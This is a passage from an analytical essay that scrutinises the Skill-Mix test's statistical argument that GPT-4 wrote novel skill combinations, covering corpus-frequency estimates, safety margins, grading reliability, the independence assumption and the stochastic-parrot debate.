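Other theories describe the order in which models learn skills. In the "quanta" picture, which *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses, a model either has a skill or lacks it, and acquires the most useful skills first. Repeating the same training text doesn't supply new rare skills. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Physics of Skill Learning*, found a related "domino effect", in which a network starts learning one task quickly only after it has finished learning another. Their first model treats skills as independent,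 which they admit "may not be fully realistic", and they drop the assumption for tasks built out of other tasks. Neither approach settles whether a model can master a combination it never saw. If a combination counts as a rare skill in its own right, the quanta picture gives no reason to expect a model to have it.

Abedsoltan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) give the most direct replacement for the joining step in *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure*. They consider tasks of T steps, with D possible operations at each step, so there are D^T tasks in all. Each step works on the output of the steps before it, so the operations are really combined. They prove that an idealised learner can master all D^T tasks after training on roughly D × ln(100DT) randomly chosen ones, given enough examples of each and a few demonstrations of the new task.

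They tested this on a puzzle in which a model is given a row of zeros and ones and must determine whether the digits in certain secret positions add up to an odd number. It has to infer the positions from solved examples. With seven secret positions out of 15, there are 6,435 possible tasks, and a model trained on about 122 of them was over 95% accurate on the others. This worked only when the model wrote out a running answer after each secret position. When it had to give the final answer at once, it did little better than chance, no matter how many tasks it had trained on.

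In a variation with three secret positions out of ten, Abedsoltan and colleagues removed every training task that used positions 4 and 6 together, and the model still scored 96.2% on those tasks. Then they removed every task with position 5 in second place. The training data still included position 5 in other places, but the model's accuracy on the missing tasks was 45.6%, no better than guessing. The model succeeded on new combinations only when it had been trained on each part in the role it had to play. This is especially relevant to Skill-Mix because a corpus may contain plenty of metaphors but none used in the way a particular prompt requires.

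This suggests that the variety of the training data may matter more than its amount, whereas a rule based on scale emphasises the amount. *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for models that recognise images. In basic settings, their accuracy fell by 27% to 95% on unseen combinations of features. More data of the same kind was not enough to fix this, but more diverse data helped. In theory, if a model represents each feature separately and represents a combination as the sum of its features, two combinations per feature value are enough for perfect generalisation. *Learning by Analogy* (Kong, Xie and colleagues, 2025) proposes a theory that allows more complicated interactions, but it requires the model to break high-level concepts into simpler parts that it can reuse in similar contexts. *Evaluating Compositional Generalization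 in Transformers* (2026) lists several more conditions on the coverage or diversity of training data, from work in vision and other fields.

Whether a model can combine skills also depends on how they fit together. Arora and Goyal's guarantee treats all subsets with the same number of skills alike. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025) describes models trained by trial and error on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The models learned to solve puzzles with the pattern A/B + C even when training had left out that pattern and all its longer variants, but their success depended on the structure of the calculation as well as its length. In *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025), models had to work out a composite task from examples in the prompt. A crucial difficulty was recognising that the task was composite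 and matching each known skill to the right step. Skill-Mix removes some of that difficulty by naming and defining the skills in the prompt, but the model still has to find a sentence in which they fit together.

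## The estimate for GPT-4, step by step

Supporting the claim that GPT-4 went beyond its training data requires an estimate of how many skill combinations that data covered. Counting subsets of only 101 skills can't provide that estimate, so Yu and colleagues measured how often their skills and topics appear in ordinary text, then calculated how often five or six skills should appear together. The calculation uses three measured inputs and one large assumption, that skills appear independently of one another.

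### Measuring how rare the skills are

The group used RedPajama in place of GPT-4's secret corpus. RedPajama's official sample of 1 billion tokens has almost 39 million sentences, so the full corpus should have about 47 billion. The group rounded this up to 50 billion.

Next they drew three-sentence passages at random, paired each with a random skill, and asked GPT-4 whether the passage illustrated that skill. The prompt described the passage as a student's answer, defined the skill and asked for a yes or no. GPT-4 judged each pair 25 times, and they took the majority answer. They did the same for topics, using more than 2,000 samples for skills and more than 8,000 for topics. With at least 95% confidence, the average skill appears in at most 0.0144 of passages, or about one in 69, and the average topic in at most 0.0022, or about one in 450.

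The skill figure leaves out the 17 skills that appeared in at least 5% of passages. With those skills included, the argument would fail at k = 5. If each of the 17 had a frequency of exactly 0.05 and the other 84 averaged 0.0144, the average over all 101 skills would be about 0.020, which gives 0.39 training passages per five-skill combination. GPT-4's success rate on the full list was 0.36, so the corpus could have covered every combination that GPT-4 got right. On the shorter list, its success rate under the stricter scoring was 0.12.

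The two versions are easy to confuse. In lecture slides, Arora (2024) puts the calculation that five-skill combinations are rare beside the remark that GPT-4 "succeeds often" at k = 5. "Often" fairly describes a score of .36, but the published calculation applies only to the list on which GPT-4 scored .12.

### The expected count

If skills are independent, their frequencies multiply. When two skills each appear in one passage in 69, both appear in about one passage in 4,800. A third skill reduces this to about one in 335,000, and the topic reduces it again. Multiplying by the number of passages gives the *expected count*, the average number of training passages that show a given combination:

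expected count = (skill frequency)^k × topic frequency × number of passages.

For five skills, 0.0144 to the fifth power is about 6.2 × 10^−10. Multiplying by 0.0022 for the topic gives 1.4 × 10^−12, and multiplying by 50 billion passages gives an expected count of 0.068. The same calculation gives 4.7 for four skills and 0.00098 for six. Each additional skill makes the expected count about 69 times smaller.

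An expected count below one also limits how many combinations the corpus can cover. At 0.068 appearances per combination, a thousand different combinations appear only about 68 times in total, so the corpus can cover at most about 68 of them, and fewer if some appear more than once.

The formula treats all skills as equally common, which they are not, but this assumption makes the estimate cautious. Yu and colleagues point out that, for a fixed average frequency, combinations of skills appear most often in total when all skills are equally common. For example, two skills that each appear in 2% of passages should appear together in 0.04% of them. If one appears in 1% and the other in 3%, the average is still 2%, but they should appear together in only 0.03%.

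### Why the length of the list drops out

The length of the list, N, does not appear in the formula for the expected count and has no effect on the final result. The argument in the paper's abstract, however, is based on the number of subsets, which depends on N.

The reason is that a longer list adds to both sides of the comparison. With N skills and T topics, the corpus should contain at most

expected count × (N choose k) × T

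appearances of the combinations. If GPT-4 answered every possible prompt, it would succeed on

success rate × (N choose k) × T

of them. The number of combinations is a factor in both totals, so it cancels when we compare them.

With 84 skills, 100 topics and k = 5, there are about 3.1 billion combinations. The corpus should contain at most 210 million appearances of them, and at a success rate of .12, GPT-4 would succeed on about 370 million. Even if every appearance covered a different combination and GPT-4 succeeded on all of those, 160 million of its successes, or 43%, would still be on unseen combinations. With 1,000 equally rare skills, the limit on appearances and the number of successes would both be about 267,000 times larger, so the share would still be 43%.

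The argument therefore depends on rare skills, not on the huge number of possible combinations that most accounts of it emphasise. Adding skills to the list does not make a combination of five existing ones any less likely to be in the corpus, although a long list does make it harder for a developer to train a model on the test in advance.

### The test for novelty and its safety margin

Yu and colleagues wanted to show more than the existence of one new combination. They set the bar at a third of GPT-4's successes. The share of successes that must be unseen is at least

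1 − (expected count ÷ success rate),

and this is more than a third whenever the success rate is more than 1.5 times the expected count.

The *safety margin* is the factor by which the expected count could be too low before this conclusion fails. It equals the success rate divided by 1.5 times the expected count. The success rates in the table come from the stricter scoring, without the 17 common skills.

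| Skills (k) | Expected count | Success rate needed | GPT-4's success rate | Safety margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 (impossible) | .48 | none |
| 5 | 0.068 | .102 | .12 | 1.17 |
| 6 | 0.00098 | .0015 | .08 | 54 |

GPT-4 passes narrowly at k = 5 and easily at k = 6, where almost 99% of its successes must be on unseen combinations if the inputs are right. Yu and colleagues call the result a "guarantee", but that is too strong because the calculation assumes independence. Clustering, the tendency of certain skills to appear together, would raise the expected count.

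The margin at k = 5 is even thinner than it looks, because the calculation raises the skill frequency to the fifth power, which magnifies any error in it. If the true frequency were 0.0149 instead of 0.0144, the expected count would rise by about 19% and the conclusion would fail. At k = 6, the conclusion would hold until the frequency reached 0.028, almost twice the estimate.

A later paper from the same group illustrates the problem. Zhao and colleagues repeated the calculation for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, the size Meta reported for LLaMA-2, and estimated that it would cover 11% of five-skill combinations. They treated any success rate above 11% as evidence of new text, and noted that only GPT-4 had reached that rate in the original test. Because they dropped the factor of 1.5, their test shows only that at least one success is new, rather than more than a third. GPT-4 would have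 failed by the original standard, which would have required a success rate of 17%. Zhao and colleagues also acknowledge that GPT-4 may have trained on more than 2 trillion tokens.

At k = 4, the test can't show anything about this list of skills. The average combination should appear in the corpus between four and five times, so GPT-4 could have seen nearly every combination it got right. The test would require a success rate of 7.1, but the maximum possible is 1. Quanta Magazine based its example on four skills, and the boast about dueling also has only four. The argument could still work at k = 4 with rarer skills. With the same topics and corpus, the expected count would fall to 0.068 if the average skill appeared in about one passage in 200, rather than one in 69.

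The claims about six skills have stronger support. Arora told Quanta Magazine that GPT-4 passed six-skill tests about 10% to 15% of the time, and the magazine described the resulting text as "statistically impossible" to find in the training data. The published rates are .29 under the ordinary scoring, .19 when answers can't name their skills, and .08 when the common skills are also excluded. With an expected count of 0.00098, about one combination in a thousand appears in the corpus, so any particular match is very unlikely but not impossible.

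### How few successes there were

The safety margins are calculated as if .12 and .08 were exact, but both probably come from only a few answers. If the group filtered out common skills after drawing the combinations, only about 39 of the 100 five-skill combinations and about 32 of the six-skill ones would have remained. The group could instead have drawn new combinations from the shorter list of skills.

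The published scores suggest that they did not. They tested one of the models, Falcon-180B-Chat, on only 30 combinations at each k. In the filtered results for two skills, the fraction of its answers that showed every required skill and missed at most one of the other points was .25. No number of answers out of 30 rounds to .25, since 7 out of 30 is .23 and 8 out of 30 is .27. But 5 out of 20 is exactly .25, and about 21 of 30 random pairs should remain after filtering.

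A score of .12 would fit five successes in about 41 combinations or four in 33, and .08 would fit three in about 37 or two in 25. The standard 95% confidence interval for five out of 41 runs from 4% to 26%, so it extends well below the 10.2% the test requires as well as above it. With one fewer success, GPT-4 would have scored 9.8% and failed. Even a model whose true success rate was 6.8%, no higher than the estimated coverage, would succeed on five or more of 41 combinations about one time in seven.

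If all 100 combinations counted, the interval for .12 would narrow to about 6% to 20%, which still includes the bar. The result at k = 5 is therefore suggestive at best, however many combinations passed the filter.

At k = 6 the sample is just as small, but the required success rate is far lower, at 0.15%. Three successes out of 37 give an interval from about 1.7% to 22%, and the bottom of that range is more than ten times the required rate.

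A smaller check in the conference version of the paper also shows how much the scores can vary. Yu and colleagues reran the test using only the ten skills and ten topics they had published, and they describe the results as very close to those of the full test. GPT-4's scores were close at k = 3 (.70, against .68 in the full test) but much lower at k = 4 (.35 against .52) and k = 5 (.13 against .36). The five-skill scores in this check all fit a sample of 15 combinations, which would make .13 two successes. The ten skills may be harder to combine than average, or GPT-4 may have been unlucky, and a sample this small can't distinguish between the two.

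### Passages of the wrong length

The frequencies come from three-sentence passages, but Skill-Mix allows answers of up to k − 1 sentences. The two lengths match only at k = 4. The limit is four sentences at k = 5 and five at k = 6.

If the chance of finding a skill is proportional to the passage's length, each skill is 4/3 as common in a four-sentence passage as in a three-sentence one. The formula multiplies five of these frequencies, so the expected count rises by a factor of (4/3)^5, or about 4.2. At k = 6, each skill is 5/3 as common, and the expected count rises by a factor of (5/3)^6, or about 21.

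This correction reduces the safety margin from 1.17 to 0.28 at k = 5, and from 54 to 2.5 at k = 6. The result therefore no longer holds for five skills and holds only narrowly for six.

The true correction is probably smaller for most skills. A passage with two metaphors counts only once, so a skill's frequency usually grows more slowly than passage length. The frequency of some skills might grow faster than length, because an argument by modus ponens may take three or four sentences and a short sample could include only part of it. Topics might also become more common in longer passages, but only somewhat, because a writer who is discussing beekeeping in one sentence is usually still discussing it in the next.

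Yu and colleagues could have avoided the problem by sampling four-sentence passages for k = 5 and five-sentence passages for k = 6. This would have taken little more work than the measurement they made.

### Where the estimate is cautious

Other choices in the calculation make novelty harder to show, most importantly the use of upper bounds for the frequencies. The paper doesn't report how many passages GPT-4 judged to contain a skill or a topic, but the bounds allow a rough estimate of these counts. With about 2,000 samples, an upper bound of 0.0144 corresponds to around 20 positive judgements (1% of passages). With about 8,000 samples, a bound of 0.0022 corresponds to 10 or 11 (0.13%).

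If these lower figures are right, the average five-skill combination appears in about 0.006 training passages, one-eleventh of the published bound. The table shows how this affects the safety margin, using 47 billion sentences instead of the rounded 50 billion. The last row also uses the lower ends of the confidence intervals for GPT-4's success rates, 4.1% and 1.7%.

| Inputs | Safety margin, k = 5 | Safety margin, k = 6 |
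|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.17 | 54 |
| Adjusted for longer answers | 0.28 | 2.5 |
| Likely frequencies instead of upper bounds | 13 | 880 |
| Likely frequencies, adjusted for longer answers | 3.1 | 41 |
| The same, with the lowest plausible success rates | 1.1 | 8.7 |

On these figures, the group's caution about the frequencies roughly offsets the short passages and the small sample. This makes the five-skill result less fragile than the published margin suggests, but leaves little room for further error. One weakness of the reconstruction is that it implies the whole estimate depends on about 30 positive judgements by GPT-4. Four skills still fail even with the lower frequencies, because the expected count would be about 0.6. GPT-4 would therefore need a success rate of about .91, but it scored .48.

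The frequency estimate could also be too low. Yu and colleagues used the same method to identify common skills and to measure the average frequency of the rest, but they do not say how many samples they used to sort the skills. If they used the same samples for both, a fairly common skill that happened to appear rarely in those samples would stay on the list of remaining skills and pull the average down. The formula raises the frequency to the fifth power, so even a small bias would matter.

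The topic frequency seems more likely to be too high. If a topic's name makes up one word in a million in Google's count, it would appear in roughly one three-sentence passage in 17,000. The calculation assumes that one passage in 450 is about the topic, which is 38 times as many. Some gap is expected, because many passages about gardening never use the word "gardening", but the true frequency could still be much lower than the calculation assumes.

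The test also assumes the worst case, that GPT-4 succeeded on every covered combination, which leaves as few successes as possible for unseen ones. The calculation reaches 43% at k = 5 this way. But GPT-4 failed on most of the combinations it was given, presumably including some covered ones. If it succeeded equally often on covered and unseen combinations, about 93% of its successes would be on unseen ones, even with the published frequencies. The true share is probably between these two figures, because combinations that people have already used are likely to be more natural and therefore easier.

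### Whether the marks are right

With a large safety margin, the conclusion can hold even if the estimate of what the corpus contains is too low, but the margin doesn't help if GPT-4's answers didn't deserve full marks. At k = 6, the whole case may depend on two or three answers, and no calculation about the corpus would make up for grading errors if the grader was wrong about them.

This is a real possibility because GPT-4 often came close to succeeding. Under the stricter scoring, its best attempt at a five-skill combination earned credit for 79% of the skills on average, or about four out of five. For six skills (k = 6), the figure was 76%. So in many cases, a single generous judgement could turn a failure into a success.

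Yu and colleagues give an example of such a failure. Writing about the Ottoman Empire, GPT-4 credited victories to bold strategy and blamed defeats on the weather, then asked whether all men who wield knives are criminals. It ended by asking, "if it weren't for Mehmed the Conqueror's rule, wouldn't Istanbul lack its Ottoman charm?" They say the answer fails because it does not illustrate modus ponens correctly. A hurried grader might have accepted it because the last question has an "if" and a consequence, but the question never completes the argument.

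The best-of-three rule makes such mistakes matter more, since one wrong full mark in three attempts counts as a success. If the grader wrongly gave full marks to about 4% of attempts, and the errors were independent, the errors alone would produce a success rate of .12. An error rate just under 3% would produce .08.

The comparison with five human graders can't rule out errors of this size. GPT-4's marks were about as close to the humans' average as the humans' own marks were, and LLaMA-2's were almost as close, but the humans' spread of 0.261 is large for a mark between 0 and 1. If the graders gave only whole points, at least one of the five must have disagreed with the others on about half of the points. GPT-4 may grade as well as a typical person and still be unreliable about full marks, which require eight correct judgements at k = 5.

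The human graders also tended to give the point for making sense less often than the model graders, which gave it to more than 90% of the answers. This was probably because GPT-4 had condensed its first attempt into fewer sentences. Full marks require this point, so human grading would probably have lowered GPT-4's success rate. GPT-4 was also grading itself, and Yu and colleagues noticed that graders favoured models from their own family, though the effect was smaller for GPT models than for LLaMA-2.

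When GPT-4 judged random passages from RedPajama, it found the skill it was checking for in at most 1.44% of them, so it doesn't find skills indiscriminately. This is only partly reassuring, because random passages usually contain no attempt at the skill, and a failed attempt is harder to judge.

Zhao and colleagues provide a better check by comparing GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus as graders. At k = 5, GPT-4 gave full marks on 6% of combinations and both graders did so on 5%, so Claude agreed with about five out of six of GPT-4's full marks. At k = 4, the figures were 15% and 12%. Claude therefore agreed with most of GPT-4's full marks, although it was the more generous grader and the answers were not GPT-4's own. If five-sixths of the original successes at k = 5 were sound, the success rate would fall from .12 to .10, just below the bar of .102. The same correction at k = 6 would lower the rate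 from .08 to about .067, which is still 45 times the bar for that k.

A more lenient grader would not necessarily strengthen the argument. LLaMA-2 graded GPT-4's five-skill answers much more leniently, but it would presumably have found more skills in RedPajama too. If it found each skill 1.4 times as often as GPT-4 did, the expected count for five skills would be more than five times as high. A fair test has to apply the same standard to the model's answers and to the corpus. Yu and colleagues came close to this by using GPT-4 to grade both, with similar prompts. But they took the majority of 25 judgements for each corpus passage and of only three for each of GPT-4's answers, so chance grading errors were more likely for the answers. Grading the few successful answers another 22 times would have removed this difference with little extra work.

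## The view that new combinations prove little

A sceptic can accept the estimate that some of GPT-4's full-marks answers show skill combinations that no training passage contained, and still ask what this shows about the model. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using probabilities of how they combine, "but without any reference to meaning". Stitching pieces together usually makes something new, so the main claim behind the phrase "stochastic parrot" is that language models produce text without reference to meaning, not that they only copy.

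"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" argues that language pairs forms with meanings, but the training data contains only forms. People speak with an intention and some idea of what the listener knows, whereas a model's training never included sharing thoughts with a listener. When the output seems coherent, the reader has supplied the meaning.

In the interview *Unsafe AI for Education* (Bender, Costello and colleagues, 2025), Costello asked Bender whether novel output counts against the "stochastic parrot" metaphor. Bender replied that the word "stochastic" already allows for it, because the model is "parroting things back, but not verbatim". Bender also preferred the verb "to parrot" (to repeat without understanding) to the image of the bird.

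Skill-Mix tests for new combinations rather than for understanding. Yu and colleagues admit that it is unclear what going beyond a stochastic parrot would mean, so for their purposes they define it as correctly using a combination of skills and a topic that the model had not seen in training. They introduce the wider debate as a question of whether models "actually understand the world, or at a minimum produce novel thoughts". Someone can accept that models produce novel thoughts and still deny that they understand the world.

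### Text that no corpus contains

Unseen text is very easy to produce. Take a corpus of three sentences: "The old duelist blamed the mud." "The gardener blamed the old fence." "The mud ruined the duel." A program records only which word follows which, then writes by repeatedly picking any word that has followed the last one. (Neither this example nor its arithmetic comes from a published paper.)

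The program can write "The gardener blamed the mud", which is not in the corpus. A reader might see self-serving bias in it, although the program has no information about gardeners or blame beyond the order of the words. It can also write "The mud ruined the gardener blamed the duel". The corpus is 17 words long, but its word pairs allow 1,019 different strings of 20 words that begin with "the".

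The same thing happens with a corpus of realistic size. Suppose ten words are equally likely to follow each word, a modest assumption for English. After the first word, there are 10^19 ways to write the next 19. RedPajama's 1.2 trillion tokens contain at most 1.2 trillion strings of 20 words, so the chance that the program's output is already in the corpus is at most about one in 8 million.

Skill-Mix requires much more than this. An answer must show every skill correctly, stay on topic and make sense, and most of the program's output wouldn't make sense. Even a system that ignored the prompt and returned a random passage by a human writer would match a given five-skill combination only about once in 730 billion tries, assuming the skills occur independently at their published frequencies. GPT-4's success rate was 12%.

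This rules out a model that combines forms haphazardly, if that means without regard to the prompt. But much easier tests rule it out too. Older n-gram models choose each word from the few before it, usually five or fewer, so they would drift off topic almost immediately. Any chatbot that stays on beekeeping for three sentences does better, and we can see that without counting combinations. Bender, Gebru and colleagues knew that newer models take in far more context and can seem coherent over whole paragraphs, but they still denied that the models refer to meaning.

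The rubric's standard of correctness is also narrow. An answer must use its skills properly, but its claims need not be true, and several of the skills are fallacies that a good answer must commit. Arora told Quanta Magazine that the work does not address the accuracy of what models write and that "it's arguing for originality".

### How far an unseen combination is from the training data

The Skill-Mix abstract exists in two versions that differ on how original the text must be. In the version on the website of NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, Yu and colleagues write that the test will probably require a model to produce "text it has not seen in the training set". The word-pair program could meet that standard. The abstract of the full 2023 paper instead refers to text "significantly different from any text in the training set". The NeurIPS version is undated, so it is unclear whether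 the group strengthened or relaxed the claim.

The second wording is the more interesting claim, but the calculation behind it doesn't measure how different the text is. It counts only passages that match the whole combination, and a passage that matches most of it could be nearly as useful to a model. The table extends the calculation to such passages, again assuming independence and using the published upper bounds for the frequencies.

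| What a training passage shares with the prompt | Average number of passages, k = 5 | Average number of passages, k = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| All the skills and the topic | 0.068 | 0.00098 |
| All the skills, on any topic | 31 | 0.45 |
| All but one of the skills, and the topic | 24 | 0.41 |

At k = 5, a typical unseen combination is unseen only because of its topic. GPT-4 may have trained on about 30 passages that combined the same five skills, none of them about beekeeping. At the lower frequencies that seem more likely, the figures of 31 and 24 fall to about 5 and 3, so most combinations would probably still have a close match in the corpus.

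Moving five skills from chess to beekeeping requires adapting both the metaphor and the physics to the new topic. But this is easier than combining the five skills for the first time, and "significantly different" seems to overstate how much the result has changed. The phrase fits the six-skill answers better. Using the lower frequencies, both kinds of near match average 0.05 or less at k = 6, so most six-skill combinations would have neither.

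### Where one skill ends and another begins

Whether a combination is unseen also depends on how the list divides skills. Suppose someone splits every skill into ten equally common varieties, so that "metaphor" becomes metaphors about dancing, metaphors about machinery and so on. Each variety is a tenth as common as the original skill, so the expected count for a combination of five falls by a factor of 100,000, to less than one millionth.

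If someone merges the skills into groups of ten and accepts any skill from a group, the same arithmetic implies that the average combination of five groups and a topic should appear in about 5,000 passages. The corpus and GPT-4's writing are the same in both cases. If the skills are divided finely enough, every passage has a unique set of skills and every combination is unseen. Every topic in the corpus is covered if the only skill is "writing prose".

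Yu and colleagues can reply that they took most of their skills from textbooks rather than choosing them to favor GPT-4. Splitting those skills into finer ones afterwards would also prove nothing unless someone tested the model on them. A model asked for a metaphor can pick an easy one, which it can't do when asked for a metaphor about machinery, so its success rate would probably fall along with the expected count.

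This is a good answer to the charge of rigging, but it doesn't show that the list is the right one. Wikipedia's entries reflect distinctions that people find useful, and the processing inside a neural network may be divided quite differently. Some of the skills also overlap. The list defines the accident fallacy as a statistical syllogism that ignores an exception, and one of the paper's four-skill prompts requires both that fallacy and the statistical syllogism.

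The choice of skills for the list also depended on how common they were. The designers rejected very common skills such as pied piping, the grammatical pattern in "Which house did she buy?", but 17 common skills remained, and the argument at k = 5 works only if those are removed too. GPT-4's five-skill answers are therefore new relative to one reasonable list of skills but might not be new relative to another.

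### Skills side by side

A passage can contain several skills that have little to do with one another. The Skill-Mix rubric gives no point for connecting them.

Yu and colleagues illustrate the grading with an answer modelled on GPT-4's output. The topic is sewing, and the skills are modus ponens, metaphor and red herring (an irrelevant point that distracts from the question). The answer begins "If needles were the keys to crafting melodies" and compares every perfect stitch to a note in a symphony. It then says "but speaking of symphonies" and turns to a bird whose song sounds like Mozart.

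The grader gave a point each for the metaphor and the red herring, but none for modus ponens. The answer has the outward form of an argument, with an "if" and a "then", but it lacks the premise that needles are the keys to melodies, so it has no conclusion.

In this invented answer, the skills depend on each other: "If a seam is crooked, the coat's spine is broken; this seam is crooked, so the coat's spine is broken, but have you seen what thread costs these days?" The metaphor is part of the argument, and the speaker uses the red herring to dodge the argument's conclusion. In GPT-4's style of answer, by contrast, one could delete the bird without affecting anything else.

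By this test, the boast about dueling is a mixed case. Replacing "dance with steel" with "fight" would leave the other three skills intact. But some of the self-praise required for the self-serving bias comes from the statistical syllogism, so those two skills work together.

The limit of k − 1 sentences for k skills only slightly discourages simple listing, because one sentence can show two skills while the others show one each. A model can also use punctuation to fit more into a sentence. In one failed four-skill answer, GPT-4 reasons badly about left-handed duelists and then adds, after a semicolon, "isn't the design of our duel arena beautiful?"

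But people do the same thing. A human answer in the paper, also about sewing, ends with the proverb "stitches in time save nine", apparently to supply the metaphor. If the rubric required skills to work together, human writers would lose marks too.

The prompt also includes an example of each skill, which the model can imitate. In the example of self-serving bias, the speaker says "If I do well on the exam, it's because of my academic prowess" and blames poor results on the teaching. GPT-4's failed answer about the Ottoman Empire has the same structure, with conquest in place of exams. GPT-4's question about men who wield knives resembles the example of the accident fallacy, which is that surgeons are criminals because they cut people with knives. The example of a statistical syllogism is about a man named Gareth, and two other models wrote about a duelist named Gareth. Even a thorough search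 of the training corpus would miss these sources.

These answers all failed, so they are weak evidence about how GPT-4 produced its successful ones. Following a pattern is not always shallow, either. To change the subject from exams to conquest, a model has to keep the structure of taking credit and shifting blame while replacing nearly everything else.

*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (2025) defends a middle position of this kind, in which models extrapolate from their training data in a direction that the prompt sets. In one example, models saw the made-up idiom "winking at pringles" used once to mean "to indulge in frivolity", and could then interpret and reason about new uses of it. This takes more than storing familiar phrases, but the paper does not treat it as general intelligence.

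### The older argument about lookup tables

Philosophers have had a similar dispute about intelligence. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Ned Block argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. He imagined a machine that finds its replies in a huge table of stored answers. *Representation in large language models* (2025) recounts that the table was meant to mimic the way Block's aunt Bertha talked. The machine would converse like an intelligent person but have no intelligence. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour, rather than its internal processes, shows this.

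Shieber (2014), in *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, objected that nobody could build a machine that passes the Turing test by memorisation. To pass, a machine must converse well enough to be taken for a person, and the number of possible conversations grows exponentially with their length. With ten choices for each word, a conversation of 100 words has 10^100 versions, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Shieber calculated how much information space and time can hold and transmit, and reported in a 2015 blog post, *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence*, that a memorising machine could pass a test of "no more than a few seconds".

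The case for novelty in Skill-Mix has the same structure. It holds that there are too many cases to store an answer for each, so a system that handles them must be doing something other than retrieving stored answers. *The Information-theoretic and Algorithmic Approach to Human, Animal and Artificial Cognition* (2015) argues in this way that the human mind is not a lookup table, because people can pass the Turing test and no one could pass it by brute force with a table.

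Shieber's version of the argument is more secure because it relies on physical limits, not on an estimate of what people have written. A table of answers to every five-skill prompt, by contrast, would fit in a large modern model. Such a table is implausible mainly because nothing in training would have favored one.

Even if we rule out a lookup table, several explanations for a model's success remain. *Representation in large language models* observes that a multiplication table that stops at 12 × 12 can't give the answer to 13 × 12. A pupil who answers 156 must have a method, but may be following the steps of long multiplication without knowing why they work. Likewise, a model that succeeds on an unseen combination may understand the task, or it may be filling in templates or applying local rules such as "write 'if' and 'then' for modus ponens".

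*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) considers the sceptical possibility that language models memorise a great deal of data and use shallow heuristics to extend it to new prompts. In response, it cites an experiment in which a model learned modular addition, the arithmetic of a clock face, where 9 + 5 makes 2. The model first memorised answers and then learned a general method, after which training removed the parts that had done the memorising. So training can replace stored answers with a general method. But clock arithmetic has a single exact rule to find, and the experiment doesn't tell us whether anything similar happened when GPT-4 learned to write metaphors.

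### Several claims under one name

People disagree partly because they use "stochastic parrot" for different claims. In *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) sorts sceptics' arguments by the limit they allege. Some sceptics argue that language models can't represent what human-level language requires, and others that models can't learn it from a feasible amount of data. A third group argues that producing human-level language isn't a matter of computation at all, which Guerzhoy calls a category-error argument.

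Guerzhoy takes "stochastic parrots" to be an analogy with n-gram models, and therefore a claim about what models can represent. For instance, an n-gram model can't add two arbitrary whole numbers. On this reading, GPT-4 is clearly not a parrot, and showing this doesn't require a test as elaborate as Skill-Mix. But the reading is doubtful, because *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* contrasts n-gram models with newer models and applies the phrase to both.

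In a related argument from 2020, Bender and Alexander Koller claim that training on text alone cannot, even in principle, lead a model to learn meaning. Guerzhoy classifies this argument partly as a category error. Gyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, objects that the claim is true by definition. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between expressions and what a speaker intends to communicate about something outside language. Training text contains only the expressions, so the conclusion follows regardless of what a model can do. If Gyges is right, no success rate on Skill-Mix could count against the argument.

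Gyges also says the argument no longer applies to leading models. Developers train these models on images as well as text, and on feedback such as whether a program runs correctly, and Bender and Koller accepted that a model could learn some meaning from such data. This is a serious reply, but it depends on how developers train the models, not on whether the output is new.

*LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) addresses a testable version of this view, the "strong stochastic parrot hypothesis" that surface patterns, such as which tokens tend to occur together, can ultimately explain a model's behaviour. The paper tests this hypothesis with tasks based on invented languages. It argues that if models consistently respond as the paper's own account predicts, explanations based only on surface patterns become harder to maintain. Skill-Mix is less suited to this question because its answers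 are in ordinary English, where phrases like "if ... then" and "speaking of" are surface signs of the skills the grader is looking for.

Someone can doubt that language models understand meaning and still accept that they are capable. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) argues that deciding what kind of thing a model is does not settle how well it performs. The paper warns that people who judge performance by the parrot metaphor may underestimate what models can do, which could make them more vulnerable to the risks of using the models and less inclined to support regulation.

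## Whether skills occur independently in real text

The estimate for GPT-4 depends on skills occurring independently. If people who argue in metaphors also like to change the subject, one in 20 passages with a metaphor might also contain a red herring, rather than one in 69, and the estimate for the pair would be more than three times too low.

### What the assumption requires

Multiplying five frequencies requires more than independence between pairs of skills. Each time the calculation adds a skill, it assumes that passages with all the earlier skills contain the new one at the usual rate. For the fifth skill, this means passages with a metaphor, a red herring, modus ponens and self-serving bias contain statistical syllogisms no more often than other passages do. The calculation makes the same assumption about the topic.

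Yu and colleagues acknowledge the assumption in a footnote, saying that testing it for large k would take too much computation, "but we verified it for k = 2". Neither the appendix of the conference paper nor the 2023 version gives data for this check, so readers can't tell which pairs Yu and colleagues tested, or how large a departure from independence their check would have detected. The sampling described in the appendix can't have tested pairs, because GPT-4 judged each passage for only one randomly chosen skill. Even if GPT-4 had checked 2,000 passages for a pair of average frequency, the expected number of matches would have been less than one.

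Even a perfect check that every pair of skills is independent would not show that larger combinations are. For example, a corpus could have four equally common types of passage: some with only a metaphor, some with only a red herring, some with only modus ponens, and some with all three. Each skill would appear in half of the passages and each pair in a quarter, as expected if the skills were independent. But all three would appear together in a quarter of the passages, rather than the eighth obtained by multiplying their frequencies.

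With rare skills, the error can be far larger. Suppose five skills each have a frequency of 0.0144, and any passage with two of them has all five. Each pair could still appear exactly as often as independence predicts, but all five together would then appear about 335,000 times as often as it predicts. Real text is surely nothing like this, but checking only pairs (k = 2) can't rule out milder versions.

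### How little clustering it takes

A simple model, which is not from the published papers, shows how sensitive the estimate is. Suppose the listed skills appear only in a fraction f of passages, such as arguments, rhetoric and textbooks, and appear independently of one another there. To have the same overall frequency p, each skill must have a frequency of p/f within that fraction. The share of all passages that show k given skills is then

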